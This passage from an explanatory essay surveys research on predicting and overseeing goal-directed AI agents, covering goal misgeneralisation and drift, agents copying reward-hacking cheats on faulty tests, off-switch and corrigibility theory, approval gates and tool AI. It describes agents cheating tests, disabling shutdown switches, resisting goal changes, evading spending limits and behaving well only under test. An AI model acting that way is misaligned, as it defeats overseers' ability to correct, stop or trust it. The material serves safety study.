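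Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice. In the simplest case, the AI has no other information about the patient. Write z for the new condition, P(z) for how common it was in the record, and P(success, z) for the share of patients on a treatment who had the condition and did well. At worst, B would fail for everyone who lacked the condition in the record, and at best A would work for all of them. The observer can rule out A only if B's worst case beats A's best case:

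P_B(success, z) > P_A(success, z) + 1 − P(z)

With the numbers above, the inequality fails, because 0.4 is less than 0.2 + 0.6. But suppose 90 per cent of the original patients had good blood pressure, and the treatments worked equally well among them. The inequality would then hold, because 0.9 is greater than 0.45 + 0.1, and the observer could be certain that the AI wouldn't choose A. The observer can learn more from the record when the new condition was more common in it.

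Another of their theorems shows that when an AI learns that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any choice, however long the record is. Records from several different settings narrow the possibilities, and data about the new patients can too.

These limits apply to what an observer can prove from the record alone. The observer may also know how the AI was trained, or that one of the two world models is medically absurd. An experimenter who can give the agent new goals can learn more than someone who only watches. Richens and colleagues showed this by recovering world models from agents' bets.

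Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that pursues its own measure of health, which usually agrees with the doctors' measure. The observer can then rule out fewer of the AI's possible choices, and if the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the record can't rule out any.

### Two goals that fit the same record

We can be unsure of an assistant's goal even if we know what it knows. Suppose the traveller's assistant has booked fifty journeys, all by train, and she arrived on time for every meeting. She approves at once whenever it proposes a train, but questions any other proposal. Its goal may be to get her to meetings on time, or to get her approval without a question.

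| Situation | Goal: she arrives on time | Goal: she approves at once |
|---|---|---|
| The train arrives before the meeting, as on all fifty journeys | Train | Train |
| Engineering works make the train late, only the assistant knows, and a coach would be on time | Coach | Train |

An observer who starts out thinking the two goals are equally likely will still think so after fifty journeys, or a hundred, because both goals predict every booking perfectly. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, which scores how well a goal predicts a system's choices, would also give both goals the same score. A single journey during the engineering works would show which goal the traveller has, but the observer may not find out until she has missed her meeting.

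*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this "goal-environment ambiguity" and describes a case much like the assistant's. If developers train an AI on an evaluator's judgements, it may learn to predict what the evaluator will say instead of to be honest, even if every judgement during training was correct.

An agent shows goal misgeneralisation if it remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues describe this in a 2022 paper, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character gets past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. An observer who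 assumed that the agent's goal was to reach the coin, as it had been rewarded for doing, would have predicted its behaviour correctly on every training level.

More varied training helps only if it gives enough weight to the situations in which the goals differ. Suppose the coin is somewhere else in one level out of a thousand. An agent that always runs to the right still succeeds in 99.9 per cent of levels, so changing its behaviour would barely raise the average score that training usually maximises. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that minimises the worst regret, the gap between the agent's score in a level and the best possible score there. The agent that runs right has the largest possible regret in the unusual level, so this method concentrates on that level. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training nearly maximises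 the average score, but not when it nearly minimises the worst regret. In simulated grids, existing regret-based methods were more robust, although they didn't always find the policy that minimises the worst regret.

The proof doesn't help if the training levels never separate the two goals. An observer might then try to predict the learned goal from how the agent was trained. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this with agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. It notes that researchers know comparatively little about how a sequence of training stages shapes an agent's behaviour in new situations.

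### Goals that drift during the work

A user can usually read the goal of an agent built on a language model in its instructions, but the agent may not keep to it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this "goal drift" in a simulated investment firm. They told a model to manage a portfolio with a single goal, either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Every quarter the model received prices and money to invest. It also received news and emails favouring the other goal, such as a complaint from a stakeholder, but no instruction to change its goal.

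The drift score measures how much the share of money the agent invests according to its goal drops under this pressure. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2. The researchers ran each test 20 times on four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

When the instructions only stated the goal, the models drifted in both directions. Scores after 30 quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Drift fell sharply when the instructions added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since a human manager might also weigh what stakeholders want.

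In a harder test, the agent was told to pursue profits temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always invested new money correctly, even after 64 quarters, and its only lapse was sometimes failing to sell a few of the old shares. The other models also drifted more by failing to sell than by buying the wrong shares.

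To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking quarters with meaningless text of the same length. Drift was much lower, so the distance from the original instructions explained little of it. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. The agents seemed to be continuing the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

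Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the profit test with more explicit instructions on models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 quarters. They then had these models take over a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the goal. In another test, they changed the written goal from profits to emissions after 15 quarters, without announcing it in the conversation. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, so an observer who had read only the current instructions would have predicted the wrong investments.

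### Copying a teammate's cheat

An agent may copy other agents' behavior as well as its own earlier work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents pick up cheating from one another, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or break the instructions by writing code specially to pass it.

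On ordinary problems, the goals of writing correct code and of passing the tests lead to the same program. The faulty test makes them lead to different programs, just as the engineering works separated the goals in the assistant example. When agents using the model GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of submissions. Of those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 per cent also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

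The effect differed between models. The table shows how many agents cheated in an experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

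A cheat in the record might work as permission, or it might show agents how to pass the test. Vaid found evidence for both. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent, although the code was the same. Single agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they were told only that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 when they weren't told this. Both results suggest that permission matters. But when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who saw one still cheated, so even a rejected cheat may have shown them how to pass the test.

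The habit also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. The figure was 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. The influence therefore seems to have come mostly from the conversation, since the models didn't change.

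Vaid planted one agent that always cheated in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the cheating rate at 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

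Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. But they show that knowing a model and its instructions may not be enough to predict it. Someone who knew only that an agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and was forbidden to cheat couldn't tell whether its chance of cheating was 7 per cent or 94, but could predict its behaviour quite well after also reading the team's record.

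### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model that fails may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may be failing in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by giving models the same task many times and splitting their error:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ from each other. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose each of three assistants has to get its owner to a meeting at exactly ten, and we measure the error in squared minutes.

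| Arrival on repeated runs | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always an hour late | 3,600 | 0 | 3,600 | 0% |
| An hour early or an hour late, equally often | 0 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 100% |
| On time or an hour late, equally often | 900 | 900 | 1,800 | 50% |

The first assistant is wrong but perfectly predictable, and an observer could describe it as aiming for eleven o'clock. The second has the same total error, but its behavior doesn't fit any single target arrival time.

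Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from inconsistency between attempts. Harder questions could both take longer and produce more scattered answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were less consistent with one another than the shorter ones, but about as accurate.

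On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally or less consistent, though this trend was noisy. In another experiment, small networks were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

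Averaging several answers reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. In an experiment with o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged. But an agent often can't undo an action and try again, and choices such as which train to catch can't be averaged.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may fail more like an industrial accident than like an agent pursuing a goal of its own. If so, an observer who treats a model as pursuing a stable goal will predict its successes better than its failures, especially on long tasks. Knowing the goal would still help predict failures that come from rewarding the wrong thing in training. The researchers consider such failures relatively more important in light of their results.

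The blogger RobertM objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the measure is only a ratio. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score as almost completely incoherent even though it hardly ever goes wrong. RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. In the comments on the post, the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and revised their summary. They maintained that the effect of task length was extremely robust, and that the ratio measures what they had set out to study, which is what a model's failures look like.

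*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* also questions the effect of length. Longer reasoning can make more answers look plausible, so longer attempts at the same question might vary more because of the question rather than the model. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the result but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

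RobertM's objection about deception matters most for prediction. A model might behave well whenever it could be under test and pursue another goal elsewhere, and RobertM argues that the paper largely assumes this won't happen. The researchers reply that such a model would consistently produce the wrong outcome, so its errors would count as bias. That is true only if the tests include situations where its goal and the intended one lead to different actions. An assistant that wanted quick approval would have made no errors on the fifty journeys when the trains were on time.

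## What does it take to steer or stop an agent that chooses for itself?

The traveller may not know how her assistant will get her to the meeting, but she and its developers can still influence what it does. They can change its goal, its knowledge or the actions available to it. They can also veto an action it has chosen, or halt one already under way.

### Five places to intervene

What each intervention achieves depends on how the agent selects its actions.

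| Where people intervene | Reactive agent | Goal-driven agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Nothing changes until someone rewrites the rules | A new goal redirects later choices, but perhaps not in the way people meant |
| Knowledge | New information matters only if a rule refers to it | New information can change the choice without a new rule, if the agent believes it |
| Available actions | The agent can't take a removed action, and falls back on its next rule if it has one | The agent can't take a removed action, but may reach the same outcome another way |
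| Choice | A veto blocks the action, but the rule may propose it again | A veto blocks the action, but the agent may propose a substitute |
| Execution | Cutting the power stops the agent | Cutting the power stops the agent, unless it has already prevented this |

If the developers remove the tool for booking trains, an assistant whose only rule is "if cancelled, book the train" can do nothing. The goal-driven assistant may hire a car instead, and if it loses that tool too, it may email a travel agent. Removing a tool guarantees that the assistant won't use it, but not that the assistant won't arrange the trip another way. Similarly, if the harness rejects any single booking above 150 euros, the assistant can still spend 180 by making two bookings of 90.

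Changing an agent's goal affects all these routes at once, but people can be less sure that the change will take effect. When Menon and colleagues changed the written goal of their simulated investment managers, some models kept investing for the old one. Giving an agent new information is no more reliable. The single-minded assistant still booked a journey after the meeting was cancelled.

An approval gate is code in the harness that holds an action until a person approves it. It works regardless of how the model chose the action. But it covers only the actions that pass through it, and its effectiveness depends on the judgement of the person reviewing them.

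Halting an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, and stopping halfway can be dangerous. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an agent that has started to put up a building. If the agent lets go of its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby, but if it first takes down everything it has built, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days.

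### Why an agent might avoid its off switch

Suppose an assistant has a 0.9 chance of reaching its goal if it keeps running and no chance if someone switches it off, and it estimates a 20 per cent chance of being switched off. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Disabling the switch raises this to 0.9, provided that doing so doesn't interfere with the task. An agent that takes whichever action is most likely to achieve its goal will therefore disable the switch, even though nobody gave it the goal of staying on. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" as a short version of this argument.

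The same reasoning applies to a change of goal. An agent that maximises one utility function will usually score lower on that function if its programmers replace it with another, so it has a reason to resist the change. Soares and colleagues point out that the agent still has this reason after it learns that the programmers meant to give it the other function all along.

The argument rests on assumptions, and the incentive weakens or disappears when they fail:

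- The agent compares outcomes, and its world model includes the switch. A thermostat has no such model, so it has no reason to protect itself.
- The agent can influence the switch cheaply enough. If disabling it took so long that the chance of success fell from 0.9 to 0.7, the assistant would do better to leave the switch alone and accept 0.72.
- The goal requires the agent to keep running. If another assistant would take over the booking and do it equally well, the traveller's assistant loses nothing by stopping.
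- The agent treats its goal as settled. If it adopted the goal from its owner and she switches it off, it may conclude that she no longer wants the trip, so that finishing the booking would achieve nothing.
- The agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or counts them as equally good. *The Veto Variable* describes a shutdown proposal by Thornley that deliberately breaks this assumption.

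*The Veto Variable* argues that an agent devoted to human welfare would have no reason to destroy the people it serves, but could still gain by making them less likely to overrule it, and it could do so without hurting anyone.

It is less clear how many goals create such an incentive. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. Their theorem concerns optimal policies, not trained systems. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow replies that if we picked an agent's desires at random, we should not think it more likely than not to promote its own survival. *The Veto Variable* answers that once an agent has a goal that takes time to achieve, an early shutdown lowers its chance of success by definition, whatever is true of randomly chosen goals. That is right, but it establishes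 only the direction of the incentive, and an assistant may have many stronger reasons not to interfere with its off switch.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what would give an agent a positive reason to keep its off switch working. In their model, a robot considering an action on behalf of a human can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to maximise the human's utility, but it doesn't know what the action is worth to her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) represents this uncertainty by drawing the action's value at random and revealing it only to the human.

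Suppose the action is worth +100 to the human with probability 0.7 and −100 otherwise, and that switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, it can expect

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40

If it waits and the human always judges correctly, she permits the good action and stops the bad one, so it can expect

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70

The robot gains 30 by waiting because the human's decision gives it information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

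People make mistakes, though. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, the robot can expect

0.7 × 100 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 100 × e = 70 − 100e

If the human is wrong with probability e = 0.1, waiting is worth 60. At e = 0.3 it is worth 40, the same as acting at once. When the stakes are equal, as here, the robot should wait only if the human is wrong less often than the robot would be if it acted at once. A more confident robot therefore needs a more reliable human before it should wait.

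| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40 | 70 | 65 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 90 | 85 |
| 0.99 | 98 | 99 | 94 |

In the last row, the robot does better to bypass the human.

A constant error rate is a crude picture of human judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err more often when little is at stake. In their model, the human permits an action worth U with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 20, she permits an action worth 100 about 99 per cent of the time, but one worth 10 only 62 per cent of the time. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

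Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how quickly the human's willingness to permit an action rises with its value, E is the average over the robot's belief, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The left-hand term grows as the robot becomes more uncertain and as the human's decisions follow her interests more closely. The right-hand term is what the robot would expect to lose if her interventions were random.

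### Can designers rely on uncertainty?

How much the robot defers to a human depends on how competent it judges that human to be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch. Under their model the car rightly doesn't defer to the toddler, but it also wouldn't defer to a competent adult whom it had wrongly judged incompetent.

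Overconfidence has a similar effect. Suppose a robot's actions are good 70 per cent of the time, but it estimates 99 per cent. If the human errs 5 per cent of the time, the robot will act at once instead of waiting for the human's decision. Acting at once is worth 40 on average, while waiting would have been worth 65.

Designers could try to prevent this by making the robot less confident than the evidence warrants. In the simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this strengthened the robot's incentive to wait, but beyond a certain point it made the robot less useful. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

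The human's decision is also the robot's only source of information in this game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

Soares and colleagues had already raised a more basic objection to relying on uncertainty about goals. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing their dissatisfaction. The agent may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and willing to learn, but it would still resist being stopped from drugging them, because it is uncertain only about what meets the programmers' mistaken definition of the goal. The off-switch game avoids this problem by assuming that the robot's objective is the human's true utility and that her decisions are evidence about it.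 Designers of a real robot would have to specify correctly how a person's behaviour relates to what she wants, which may be as hard as specifying the goal.

### Compensating an agent for shutdown

Designers could instead try to make the agent indifferent to its off switch. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. The detonator alone offers little safety, because a capable AI could first take control of it or of the person. An AI that didn't care whether the explosion happened would have no reason to take control of either.

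Soares and colleagues turn this into a precise problem. They want an agent that

1. shuts down when someone presses its button,
2. has no incentive to prevent people from pressing it,
3. has no incentive to press it or to make people press it,
4. builds other agents only if they obey the button too, and
5. otherwise pursues its normal goal.

Simply rewarding an agent for shutting down doesn't work. If finishing the job is worth 0.9 to the agent and shutdown is worth 0.5, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. If shutdown is worth 1, it has a reason to get someone to press the button, and behaving alarmingly might be the easiest way.

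Utility indifference adjusts the reward so that the two cases are always equal. Let U_N be the agent's normal utility and U_S a utility that rewards shutting down. For an action a, the agent's utility is

U_N if nobody presses the button, and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

The correction f(a) adds the utility the agent would have expected if it had kept running, and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent with this correction shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't give up any of its normal utility to make a press more or less likely.

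But the agent also won't give up anything to keep the button working. Suppose it writes software for a fleet of construction machines, and making them obey the shutdown signal takes one extra minute. If the machines ignored the signal, the agent would do worse by U_S, but f(a) would cancel the loss exactly, so the agent skips that work to save the minute. This violates the fourth requirement, and Soares and colleagues consider it the harder failure to repair, because the compensation that makes the agent indifferent also causes this failure. Armstrong's version avoids it but leads the agent to act on incorrect beliefs and accept bad gambles.

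A coin toss can illustrate the other, stranger failure. Suppose the toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent can watch, or it can build a small arm that presses the agent's own button if the coin lands tails. The correction makes the agent value each plan as though nobody will press the button.

| Plan | Possible results if nothing presses the button | Value to the agent |
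|---|---|---|
| Watch the coin | Heads or tails, equally likely | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 |
| Build the arm | Heads only | 10 |

The agent builds the arm even though this doesn't make heads more likely. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. An agent that can't reach its button might commit itself to destructive behaviour after any disappointment, so that people would press the button for it. Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve this problem, but they found no utility function that met all five requirements.

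Thornley's proposal drops the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. If an agent neither prefers one of two outcomes nor counts them as equal, adding a small bonus to one need not make the agent prefer it. *The Veto Variable* calls this the leading proposal of its kind, and accepts that its own argument that agents have an incentive to avoid shutdown doesn't apply to such an agent.

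### Learning methods that ignore interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error may come to avoid interruptions without reasoning about its off switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching matters more, so the robot gets a reward of 1 for each box it fetches and 0.6 for each box it sorts. But it rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, someone has to shut it down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore gives an average reward of 0.5, ignoring travel time, and the robot may learn to stay inside, which nobody intended.

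Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, not as part of its environment. When someone presses the button, the agent takes the action that the interruption prescribes, such as standing still. Whether this biases the agent depends on how it updates its estimates. After each action, both of the methods below move the action's estimated value towards a target made up of the reward r and the value of what comes next, discounted by a factor γ:

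Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the next action that the agent actually takes)

Without discounting, the warehouse robot's best action once outside is to carry a box in, which is worth 1. Q-learning uses that value even if someone has just stopped the robot, so it learns that going outside is worth 1, and the robot keeps going out. Sarsa averages over what actually happens, including the forced stops, and values going outside at 0.5, so its robot stays inside and sorts boxes for 0.6. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that in the long run the agent behaves as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but it becomes so if its update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action forced by the interruption.

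The proofs for these two methods assume a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other and keeps trying every action. If people interrupted the agent every time it reached a certain place, it could never learn what lies beyond. The agent must therefore sometimes ignore the button, which would be hard to accept in a robot that might hurt someone. The probability that it obeys approaches 1 only in the long run. One schedule that satisfies the proof sets this probability at 1 − c/log t after t steps, where c is a constant no larger than 1. With c = 1, the agent obeys about 86 per cent of interruptions after a thousand steps and 93 per cent after a million. A smaller c raises these figures but gives the agent less chance to explore.

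Orseau and Armstrong also prove a version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. This counters the claim that a sufficiently intelligent learner must resist interruption. But they leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily have the same property. This matters because developers now commonly train language models with such methods. The result also doesn't cover interruptions the agent knows about in advance. If it is shut down at two every morning, for example, it should prepare by bringing its work to a safe state.

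### Checking choices before the agent runs

Engineers can also check an agent's choices before it runs. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) divides an autonomous system into two parts. A control system handles continuous tasks such as steering, and a separate belief-desire-intention program makes the high-level decisions that a human pilot or operator would otherwise make. Because the program's beliefs, goals and plans are explicit, a model checker can explore every path the program might take and test each one against a requirement.

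People would like to prove that nothing bad ever happens. In logical notation this is □¬bad, where □ means "at every future moment" and ¬ means "not". Dennis and colleagues argue that nobody can prove this for a machine in the real world, because the proof would need an accurate model of everything around it. They prove a more modest statement instead:

□ B ¬bad

B stands for "the agent believes", so this means that the agent always believes it is avoiding the bad outcome. The agent can also be required to act on what it believes. For example, if a robot that searches collapsed buildings believes it has found a trapped human, it must eventually either believe the human is free or intend to free them.

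The checker tries every combination of information that the sensors might deliver and confirms that the agent chooses acceptably in each case, so it doesn't have to predict what the robot will meet. This comes to require a lot of computation, because the combinations multiply as quickly as the entries in Ginsberg's tables. But the checker can test the actual decision program, not just a simplified description of it.

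Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, apply the idea to a rover that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store and must keep its distance from the steel drums. A model checker could prove that the rover never chooses a waypoint that it believes is too close to a drum. The proof would remain correct even if the map misplaced a drum by two metres and the rover drove into it. To conclude that the rover keeps its distance, engineers would need separate evidence that the map is accurate. Dennis and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method reveals such assumptions.

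The rover's design, which Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet implemented, would also let an inspector ask, "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?" The decision program would try the instruction without moving the rover, find the rule that blocks it, and report that the waypoint is too close to a drum.

### Combining verified decisions with language models

A language model has no list of plans for a checker to read, so one alternative is to limit the model's role. In *GURU* (2026), a system for engineering and operating critical equipment, language models translate what people want into a formal language and help them review evidence, but a validated reference, rather than a model, has authority over consequential decisions.

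In *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026), the model has a larger role. It supplies estimates that ordinary code uses to select the action. The travelling assistant's model might estimate that the night train has a 0.9 chance of arriving on time, and the code would then calculate the expected utilities. If the assistant makes a bad booking, its developers can tell whether the estimate, the decision rule or the execution was at fault. In three experiments, this separation reduced futile actions and improved task success.

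Other researchers check the plans a language model proposes. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) uses a language model to turn a written plan into a formal model, which a model checker then tests. With GPT-5, the method judged plans with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and missed cases) of 96.3 per cent. But the formal models didn't always capture exactly what the plans meant, so a proof about the formal model might not hold for the original plan. *Soteria* (2026) combines formally verified planning with enforcement while the agent runs.

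A checker can verify a language model's own policy if the task is small enough. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) does this for tasks where the model sees only the present state and the researchers know how the environment behaves. The checker needs the model's answer in every state that could arise, so the method is far from able to handle an assistant that reads a whole inbox.

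Simple checks may still help such an assistant. *VReAct* (2026) adds a few hundred lines of ordinary code around a language-model agent, mainly to make it stop for a stated reason. In a pilot study, checks that required no extra model calls made eight of the nine corrections. The checks use almost no computation, but nine corrections on short tasks of one type are too few to support the paper's recommendation that every agent have this layer.

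All these designs have the limit that Dennis and colleagues described, and language models make it more pressing. *Contemporary Agent Technology* warns that a language model can generate false information, which corrupts the beliefs of a belief-desire-intention agent that relies on it. Even a perfectly verified decision program would act on these false beliefs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that checking agents one at a time isn't enough when they work together, because the messages they exchange can lead to outcomes that no single agent's proof covers.

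### How people supervise agents in practice

Supervising most deployed agents means approving their actions or stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people do this with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default requires the user's approval for each action. The data come mostly from late 2025 and early 2026.

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
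|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approved all actions automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users checked fewer actions beforehand but stepped in more often while the agent was working. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and correcting. That fits the figures, but some users may just have changed a default setting they disliked. The figures also count only interventions, so they don't measure how many mistakes people missed.

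In the off-switch game, a person who approves everything permits the bad actions along with the good, so the robot can expect 40 from waiting, the same as it would get by acting at once. This suggests that an approval gate adds safety only if the person rejects some actions and chooses the right ones to reject.

People most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions). In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent also stopped by itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. This is useful only if it stops at the right moments, and Anthropic says it may not. For example, an agent that misunderstands a request without detecting the error won't ask about it.

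Anthropic also analysed nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. Humans appeared to be involved in some way in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, but in only 67 per cent on highly complex ones, where approving every step takes much longer. Overall, 80 per cent of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Claude itself classified the calls from limited context, so it may have missed later reviews or counted simulated actions as real.

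Only 0.8 per cent of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An assistant with the same mix would take about eight irreversible actions in every thousand, few enough for its owner to read each one carefully before approving it. The harness would have to recognise those actions reliably, and the owner would still need a way to notice when a series of reversible steps was leading to a result she didn't want.

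## Is it safer to build systems that do not choose their own actions?

Approval gates and off switches restrain an agent that already selects its own actions. Some researchers would rather build capable AI that leaves part of the selection to people from the start, though they disagree about which part.

### Tool AI

In 2012, the charity evaluator GiveWell was considering the Singularity Institute, a charity that studied the dangers of advanced AI and expected such AI to be an agent. Holden Karnofsky, who worked at GiveWell, objected in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that advanced AI could instead be a tool like Google Maps, which compares routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user.

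A tool and an agent both calculate which action would do best by some measure, given a set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering. It might find that killing everyone and curing all diseases would both work. An agent could carry out the first plan, but a person who read it on a tool's list would reject it.

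After the airline cancels the traveller's flight, a tool would show her the night train and the dawn flight, but it couldn't buy either ticket. Some of Karnofsky's critics replied that even a tool must act to collect data. Karnofsky answered that a tool can work with the data it has, perhaps with a few safe ways of getting more, and recommend any further collection to people. People could then stop reviewing each kind of step once it proved reliable.

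### Bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed dividing the work among many AI services, each with a limited task. A translation service may need to know a lot about history and chemistry, but its task ends when it has translated the text. For the traveller, one service might search timetables, another estimate delays and a third buy the ticket she picks. Some services could be agents, as long as their goals were narrow. Together, the services could do everything people expect of a general AI, including developing new services, without any single system pursuing broad goals of its own.

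Drexler also explains how to build an adviser that has no reason to manipulate people. Suppose the night train has a 90 per cent chance of getting the traveller to her meeting, and she will miss the meeting if she doesn't take it. She has a 60 per cent chance of taking the train if the adviser tells her the true figure, and a 95 per cent chance if it tells her that the train is certain to arrive.

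| What the adviser tells her | Chance that she reaches the meeting | Chance that she reaches it if she takes the train |
|---|---|---|
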